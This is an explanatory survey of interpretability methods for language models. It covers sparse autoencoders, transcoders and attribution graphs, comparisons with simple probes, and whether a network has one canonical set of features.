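In the toy network with five features at the corners of a pentagon, the activations (0.62, 0) can mean that feature 1 has the value 0.62, or that features 2 and 5 both have the value 1. Both readings fit exactly, but the penalty is 0.62λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favours the first. That is usually the right guess if features are rarely active together, but it is wrong whenever features 2 and 5 were both active.

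The penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. If a feature's true value is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss (1 − f)² + 0.2f is smallest at f = 0.9. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues dealt with this by calculating which features are active separately from how strongly they are active.

Few researchers would now use the 2023 recipe unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several other replacements, none of which is clearly the best. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of features, K, for each input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number, so some inputs can use more features than others.

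### From a direction to a description

The directions found in training are identified only by number. To name one, a researcher looks at the texts on which the feature is active and at the tokens it makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues studied a set of 4,096 features in detail, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is high. No single neuron is equivalent to this feature. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is good evidence that the model uses it, because the autoencoder's training took no account of the model's output.

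For the rest of the list, Claude wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. One of the researchers also scored the interpretability of a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant the researcher couldn't guess what the neuron represented.

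High scores of this kind don't prove that the features reflect what the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which automatic scores were often similar for trained and randomised models. In an earlier test, however, Bricken and colleagues shuffled a model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations, and most of the features they found either responded to single tokens or made little sense to them.

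A description of a feature can be wrong even when the feature has a precise meaning. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied features that a model uses for addition, where they could check every pair of two-digit numbers. From text examples alone, they had thought that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Few features of ordinary language allow such a complete check.

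### What the analyst still chooses

The user no longer picks the features by hand, but still picks the layer, the number of features, the sparsity penalty and the training data. Each choice affects which features the autoencoder can find.

An autoencoder describes only the activations it reads, such as the residual stream or the output of one MLP. The number of features affects how specific they are and how much of the model they cover. In Bricken and colleagues' work, 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, and 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

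Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of the sparsity setting on artificial data with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with K set to 20, but only 23.4% with K set to 50. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so an analyst might not notice a bad setting. The training data also matters, because a concept that rarely occurs in it may never get its own feature. Some researchers therefore train on extra text about the subject they want to study.

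### Scoring learned features

Once there is a list, an analyst can ask how much each feature affected an output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the indirect effect of an internal quantity z as the change in a measure m of the output when someone sets z to another value. To remove a feature with activation a, the analyst sets it to zero:

effect = m(z = a) − m(z = 0)

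The exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every active feature. A linear estimate is much cheaper:

effect ≈ a × ∂m/∂z

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient ∂m/∂z for all the features at once. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as a feature's activation falls to zero. If the output is 0 up to z = 0.5 and then rises by the same amount as z, a feature with activation 1 has an estimated effect of 1 but a true effect of 0.5. Even exact effects may not add up to the output. If the output is 6ab and both features equal 1, removing either one reduces the output from 6 to 0, so the two effects total 12.

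The autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so x = x̂ + e, where e is the error. If an analyst edits a feature and feeds the new reconstruction back into the model, the error disappears too, and its loss gets mixed up with the effect of the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change:

x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ

Marks and others developed sparse feature circuits, which connect learned features instead of neurons and include the error terms as separate nodes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marks and others used these circuits to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Someone with only word scores could not have made that repair, because deleting words changes the text rather than the classifier.

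### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced, go further and replace part of the model. They use transcoders, which imitate an MLP and so can take its place. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its training loss is

L = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

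where y is an MLP's true output, ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the size of its output weights, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. To explain one output, the researchers

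1. run the prompt and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP, so that the substitute reproduces the model's output exactly
2. fix the attention patterns and the normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) at their values for this prompt
3. calculate how much each token, feature and error term adds to each later feature and to the output
4. remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

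The strength of the connection from a source s to a target t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the weight between the two, summed over every path that doesn't pass through another feature. If a source has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.6. All the connections into a feature add up to its input, before its threshold applies.

So each feature in the graph has its own additive attribution. Everything between two features is now linear, so a source adds the same amount whichever others are present. Since there is no interaction to divide, the Shapley formula would give the same scores if absent sources counted as zero. The model still has interactions, but the method puts them in the thresholds, which the graph handles one step at a time, and in the attention patterns, which it doesn't explain.

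The error terms get no explanation either. They have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so you can't trace a path back past them.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the most important nodes doesn't come from error terms or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.58 for one with 27.

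### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers labelled the features in the pruned graph and sorted them by hand into groups with similar roles. One path runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to "say Austin" features, which make the model output "Austin". Another starts at the word "capital" and leads to "say a capital" features, which also strengthen "say Austin". A shortcut also runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph therefore supports both explanations, with the two-step route and the shortcut operating in parallel.

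These findings describe the substitute model, so the researchers tested them on the real one. They inhibited one group of features at a time by pushing them to a negative multiple of their normal activation.

- With "Dallas" inhibited, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, while "say a capital" hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- With "capital" inhibited, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, while "Texas" hardly changed.
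- With "say a capital" inhibited, the model continued with something other than a capital.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence that the model uses Texas as a middle step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't explain the change to Sacramento. Swapping in places that aren't American states also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

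Changes in the model's answer are stronger evidence for the graph than changes in other features, because the editing method holds part of the network fixed, which forces some of the effects on features to agree with the graph. But a change in the answer can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that was inactive until the researchers intervened. In the Dallas case, several different edits had the effects that the graph predicted, and an accidental route would be unlikely to produce all of them.

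Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found the same two steps, and the shortcut, in Gemma 2 2B. Arora and colleagues had already found groups of neurons for "Texas" and "say a capital" in Llama 3.1 8B, so the result doesn't depend on one model or one way of learning features.

### How much the graphs recover

An attribution graph always matches the model's output because its error terms make up any difference. Running the substitute without those terms is a harder test. Run this way, Ameisen and colleagues' best transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or was more than 80% confident about, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

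In one of their example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share from the tokens was only 37%. They also switched off features in the real model, and the effects on later features had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from the graphs. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later.

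Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs explained only a small part of what the model did. Their published cases, including Dallas, come from that quarter.

Some of the failures have known causes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little beyond the model copying the letter from the correct option. It did not explain how the model selected that option, because the attention patterns did the selecting and the method treats them as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to Anthropic's graphs. In another case, the model refused a malware request that was written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes at the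 scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal back to those words, probably because the transcoder was trained on little text of that kind.

A graph can also be wrong without showing any error. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* describes a toy model in which the researchers knew every step. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but turned a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues report a possible case in a real model. For a question about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders gave a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, while the cross-layer transcoder put all the Copenhagen features in the first layer. If the chain is real, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of what the model did. In the Dallas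 graph, this bias would tend to remove the Texas step, so finding that step anyway is some evidence that it is real.

### Comparisons with simple probes

If learned features capture a model's concepts, they should help with common practical tasks, such as detecting a concept in the model's activations. The standard tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. It usually computes a weighted sum of the activations.

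Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and trained ordinary probes on the activations at its last token. They also selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on those alone. They expected this to help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit noise.

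To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of clean training data, autoencoder probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test result. Autoencoder probes gave no overall gain when data was scarce or unbalanced, and an ordinary probe did at least as well when labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language, the autoencoder probes often did worse. One of the eight features selected for detecting the phrase "living room" responded to scientific equipment.

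*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough method to compare with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests unlike those in the training data, and gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

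The main reply is that the test favours probes because the researchers already know what to look for. Peng and others argue that sparse autoencoders are for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think the hardest step is often coming up with the right hypothesis, which a probe can then test. In their experience, researchers can see the main mechanisms in a good graph in under ten minutes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe when the target is known, and using an autoencoder when a reusable list of features helps with discovery or with comparing many questions.

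This reply matters for attribution because a probe for gender can't reveal that a model's answer depended on something nobody had thought of. But it doesn't excuse failures such as a feature that responds to laboratory equipment when the task is to find living rooms. Such a feature would be just as misleading in an attribution.

The results from 2026 are mixed. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training objective and gains about two percentage points on probing tasks with a small model. It also narrows the gap between autoencoders and ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but ordinary probes still do better. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a test of changing the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. Directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, while autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers,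 which may explain part of the difference.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with important parts left random did about as well as fully trained ones on tests of detecting and editing concepts. When an autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own features.

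More encouragingly, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that the encoder may be part of the problem. On eight text-classification datasets, autoencoder features and ordinary probes tied at 92.21%, and a third method did better than both. Like an autoencoder, this method describes activations as a sum of a few learned directions, but it searches for the best combination separately for each text, whereas an autoencoder's encoder computes one in a single step.

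Bricken and colleagues considered methods of this kind in 2023 but decided against them, partly because the methods might recover information from the activations that the model can't access. This is a problem for attribution, though not for someone who only wants an accurate classifier, because it could give credit to a feature the model never used. So the analyst would still have to change the feature in the model and see whether the output changed.

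## Is there one correct feature set, and could it be small?

Different settings and training runs give different lists of internal features for the same network. If the network has one true set of features, these differences are errors that better methods might remove. Otherwise, an analyst has to choose a list, much as someone explaining the rating of "not bad" has to choose between words and phrases. Researchers disagree about whether there is one true set, partly because they define an internal feature in different ways.

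### Four definitions and one example

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use an example that they credit to the researcher Lewis Smith. A network sees shapes that are red, green or blue, and each is a circle, a square or a triangle. Suppose each of the nine combinations has its own made-up name, and the network finds the colour and the shape separately before looking up the name. The number of features then depends on the definition:

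| Definition of a feature | Features in this network |
|---|---|
| A property that people recognise in the input | No fixed number, since "blue", "blue square" and "has corners" all qualify |
| A direction with its own function | Six, if later layers read one direction for each colour and each shape |
| The result of a basic step in the network's algorithm | Two before the answer, the colour and the shape |
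| A property that a large enough network would give its own neuron | Perhaps nine, if a larger network had a neuron for every name |

Elhage and colleagues suggested the last definition, which is hard to apply because nobody can inspect the larger network. Researchers tend to give the third definition when asked, but in practice they mostly mean a property they recognise, as long as changing its direction changes the output in a sensible way.

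The definition of a feature affects which features get credit. A blue square's name depends on colour and shape together, so with six features the Shapley formula splits that interaction equally between "blue" and "square". With nine features, it assigns the whole interaction to "blue square".

### One meaning per feature

Researchers often judge a list by whether its features are monosemantic, meaning that each has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, an ICML paper, finds five different criteria in use:

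- The feature is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language fits its behaviour.
- It has a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

In the network above, a learned "blue square" feature meets the first three criteria but fails the other two because the network uses colour and shape separately. The paper argues that only two conditions make a feature monosemantic. The feature must correspond to one variable that matters causally in the computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence or properties that only make a feature easier to understand.

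Because the level of detail is chosen, a feature can be adequate for one purpose but not for another. "Blue" may be detailed enough to explain why the network gave a particular name, but not why it fails to recognise blue in dim light.

Automatic scores usually test only a feature's description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures how much better the description predicts the feature's activations on new examples than an uninformed guess. "Blue square" would score very well even though the network never uses the combination.

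### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check that the model is safe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite Smith's point that this seems to presuppose a unique, objective set of features. Smith calls this kind of view the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network computes with is a direction in activation space and that people can understand each direction on its own. A long enough list of features would then describe the whole network. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but this doesn't imply the strong feature hypothesis.

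Smith objects that concepts have no natural size. A network could have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds or for both, and it isn't clear which of these would be the simple one. A direction could also have a specific function without representing anything in the text, like the counter a program uses to repeat a step ten times. And the reason for a system's behaviour may not be represented anywhere in the system. A chess program may choose a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, although no single part of the program contains that reason.

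One reply is that directions could be the network's real parts even if people can't understand many of them. However, current experiments can't distinguish a network that has no such parts from one whose parts people can't understand.

Another reply is that a list of features can be useful even if the network doesn't use those features internally. If the network treats all blue squares alike, an analyst can check its behaviour with nine tests, one for each combination of colour and shape. But explanations based on those nine combinations may fail on a new input, such as a yellow square. Neither reply resolves the problem of the chess program, because an attribution can divide credit only among the parts on its list. Scores for the program's stored values would miss a reason that lies in the search as a whole.

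### Splitting, merging and absorption

Leask and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They took features one at a time from the autoencoder with 1,536 and added them to the one with 768. Features that closely resembled an existing one tended to worsen the reconstruction of the layer's activations, because the same information was then included twice. But 657 of the 1,536, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller set, and adding features like these tended to improve the reconstruction. The smaller set was therefore incomplete, not just less detailed.

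Longer lists also split features into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a longer list had three features in its place.

A feature can also combine several simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It described each direction as a sum of, on average, about four simpler ones from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the shorter list isn't a complete set of basic units either.

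Merging happens because it makes the description sparser. Suppose the network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both have the value 1. The 2023 recipe's penalty is 2λ for two separate features. A single "blue square" feature points halfway between them and needs an activation of √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. Both descriptions are exact, so an autoencoder with enough features will tend to learn the nine combinations even if the network never uses them.

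In absorption, a general feature is inactive on some inputs where it should be active. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, a "starts with S" feature is active on 95% of the tokens beginning with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. If the list also has a "snake" feature, that feature can include the first-letter information, so the general one doesn't need to activate. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found cases where the specific feature influenced the model's answer about the first letter while the general feature was inactive. Adjusting the autoencoder's settings helped only partly. When "starts with S" is absorbed this way, an attribution gives it no credit, and the scores don't show that anything is missing.

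### Different random seeds

Two training runs can produce different feature lists even when the settings and data are identical. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both received the same text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired features across the two lists to maximize their total similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether the algorithm compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

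Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger feature sets reduced it. Many features without a match had good descriptions, so another run may not find a feature even if it is readable.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the lists are shorter and the comparison ignores the encoder. With more training, the share of unstable features fell but levelled off at about 8%.

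The unstable features often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features therefore mattered less on average, but one of them could still be important for the particular output an analyst wants to explain.

Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in each run, although their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

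A plane causes this problem because any pair of axes describes it equally well. For example, if a point lies at an angle of 40° on a circle of radius 1, and the output measures how far the point lies in that direction, which is 1, then the horizontal axis gets 0.59 of the credit and the vertical axis gets 0.41. Turning both axes by 30° changes these shares to 0.97 and 0.03. An analyst who treats the whole plane as one player gives it a score of 1 with either pair of axes.

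### Features with several dimensions

Some properties may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. It tested models on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months, and presented evidence that some models use the circles to work out the answer. GPT-2 also has the circles but can't do these tasks, so having a circle doesn't prove that a model calculates with it.

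In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. An autoencoder can describe a curve with a few directions that together span all of it, or with many features that each cover one stretch. They found that autoencoders mix the two, so single features don't reveal the curve. Many different sets of stretches can cover the same curve, so two training runs can produce different but equally valid feature lists.

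However, a circle in a plot doesn't have to be a continuous feature. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle in equal steps. The model's behaviour changed little near each day but quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Positions between two days didn't represent times of day either. Moving along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps between days.

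One feature per day may therefore be a fair description of the weekdays, although a score for "Monday" doesn't show that the model also represents their order. The result may not apply to temperature, which isn't limited to seven fixed values.

### Several explanations of one network

Researchers can also disagree about what a network does with its features. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two approaches to explaining a network's behaviour. One finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it. The other starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for activations that match its steps. Neither gave a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of its activation space.

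Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers still have something definite to find, because the network's internal computation is itself an explanation of the output. They count a researcher's account as faithful if its intermediate values closely match the network's at every layer, so an algorithm that reaches the right output by different steps fails the test. But this test doesn't seem to determine which of two pairs of axes to use for the same plane, because both match the activations exactly.

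Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, define basic units by a mathematical condition. If at most K features are active together, the similarity between any two directions must be below

1 / (2K − 1)

in size, which guarantees that no two combinations of features can be confused. For K = 2, the limit is 1/3. The pentagon in the toy network fails this test if we use ordinary cosines, because some of its directions have a cosine of −0.81, and (0.62, 0) did indeed have two readings. With 50 active features, the limit is only about 0.01.

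Hu and colleagues use a similarity measure that accounts for the network's activations, and score how closely a list meets the condition. Their new type of autoencoder scored above 98 out of 100 for every model and dataset they tried. They call this score "stability", but it compares features within one list, so it doesn't show that another training run would find the same list. They also found that most of the basic meanings in HowNet, a database made by experts, corresponded to several features from different layers. So even if networks have basic units, the units may be smaller than the properties people recognise.

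### Inventory, active set and task set

Whether a feature set can be small depends on what it has to cover. The inventory contains every feature the network has, the active set contains those active at one token, and the task set contains those that matter for one narrow task.

Published lists of language model features are very large and still incomplete. Anthropic's longest list for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, and its researchers thought there might be orders of magnitude more. OpenAI listed 16 million for one layer of GPT-4. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing that layer's activations with a reconstruction from those features made GPT-4 perform like a model with only 10% of its training.

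A network can represent a huge number of concepts even if only a few are present at any one token. Suppose it can represent a billion concepts, with the most common present at every token, the second at half of them, the third at a third, and so on. On average, only about 21 concepts are present at each token. The million most common account for about 14 of those 21, and the next nine million add only 2.3 more. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, but a network's features may not.

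Splitting and merging also make feature lists longer without adding new concepts. A large enough autoencoder could have a separate feature for every piece of text it was trained on. The length of a feature list is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts a network has.

Far fewer features are active at any one token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features were active at each token. In Leask and colleagues' two shortest lists, doubling the number of features from 768 to 1,536 raised the number active only from 35 to 40. These figures partly reflect the sparsity setting the researchers chose. Activations also add up over a text, and at 235 per token, a page of 650 tokens has about 153,000.

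The feature set for a single task can also be small, such as the 200 or so neurons that control whether a verb is singular or plural, or the nine connections that a weight-sparse model uses to close a quotation. But a very small set can leave out a lot, as the smallest attribution graph for the acronym did.

A short task set still can't serve the same purpose as the 14 columns in the loan table. The lender has the same columns for every borrower and knows them before anyone applies. Researchers find a task set by searching a large inventory for the parts behind one behaviour, and they usually have to search again for the next question.

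### Parts of the weights

Instead of dividing up a network's activations, researchers can divide up its weights. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Piece c measures how much of the direction v_c is in its input and outputs that much of the direction u_c. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used this approach to recover the known parts of toy networks, including some with features in superposition.

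Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, is trained to find pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed at each token. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

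VPD used about 10,000 pieces, and an average token needed 205 of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. VPD avoids splitting one broad piece into several narrow ones because the adversary can leave unneeded pieces switched on, and leaving all the narrow pieces on would make the result too large.

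This is the best evidence here that a network might have a definite number of parts, but it comes from a very small model. A constant number of pieces also doesn't prove that the pieces are the same in every run. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model did no better than it had after roughly a tenth of its training. A more persistent adversary could drastically change the output by removing pieces that VPD classified as unneeded.

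In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone can be decomposed in many ways, and that activations are needed to show which decomposition the model uses. Their method links each piece of the decomposition to a learned feature that it reads or writes. They tested it on one weight matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen3 8B. A language model read five texts, four of which activated the same piece, and had to find the odd one out. For the matrix from Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with the new method's pieces and 20% of the time with VPD's, which is no better than guessing.

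VPD had done about as well as transcoders on a similar test in the small model, so its results may not carry over to larger ones. But Cao and colleagues had to set how many pieces there are and how many are active at once, which brings back two of the choices that make autoencoder features vary.

### Does everyone need the same list?

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try feature lists of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose see a list as a useful division of activation space, not a record of what the model truly uses. Different questions need different features. A doctor checking a model's advice may want a single feature for "dosage", while an engineer who suspects the model misreads decimal points needs finer ones.

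The drawback is that attributions become hard to compare. Suppose a language model rejects a loan application, and two auditors explain the decision using feature lists trained from different random seeds. At the overlap measured for Llama 3 8B, about 70% of the features in each list would have no close match in the other, so the auditors couldn't compare most of their scores. A developer could also train many lists and publish the one that gives race the least credit, much as Hwang and colleagues searched for age bins that hid the influence of age.

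But the auditors only need to agree on a list, as they already do with tokens, even if it isn't the one correct list. A regulator could require developers to publish a list before anyone asks for an explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues show how to make such a list depend less on chance by pooling the features from several runs, keeping those that reappear most often and briefly training the result. Their list reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. The agreed list could still lack the feature that decided the application, so the developer should also report how much of the output the list leaves unexplained.

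The auditors can also test their explanations without matching any features. If one explanation implies that the applicant's gender mattered and the other implies that it didn't, they can change the gender and run the model again. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without interpreting either one. A regulator could use it to estimate whether two lenders' models work in the same way, but it wouldn't explain why either model rejected the applicant.
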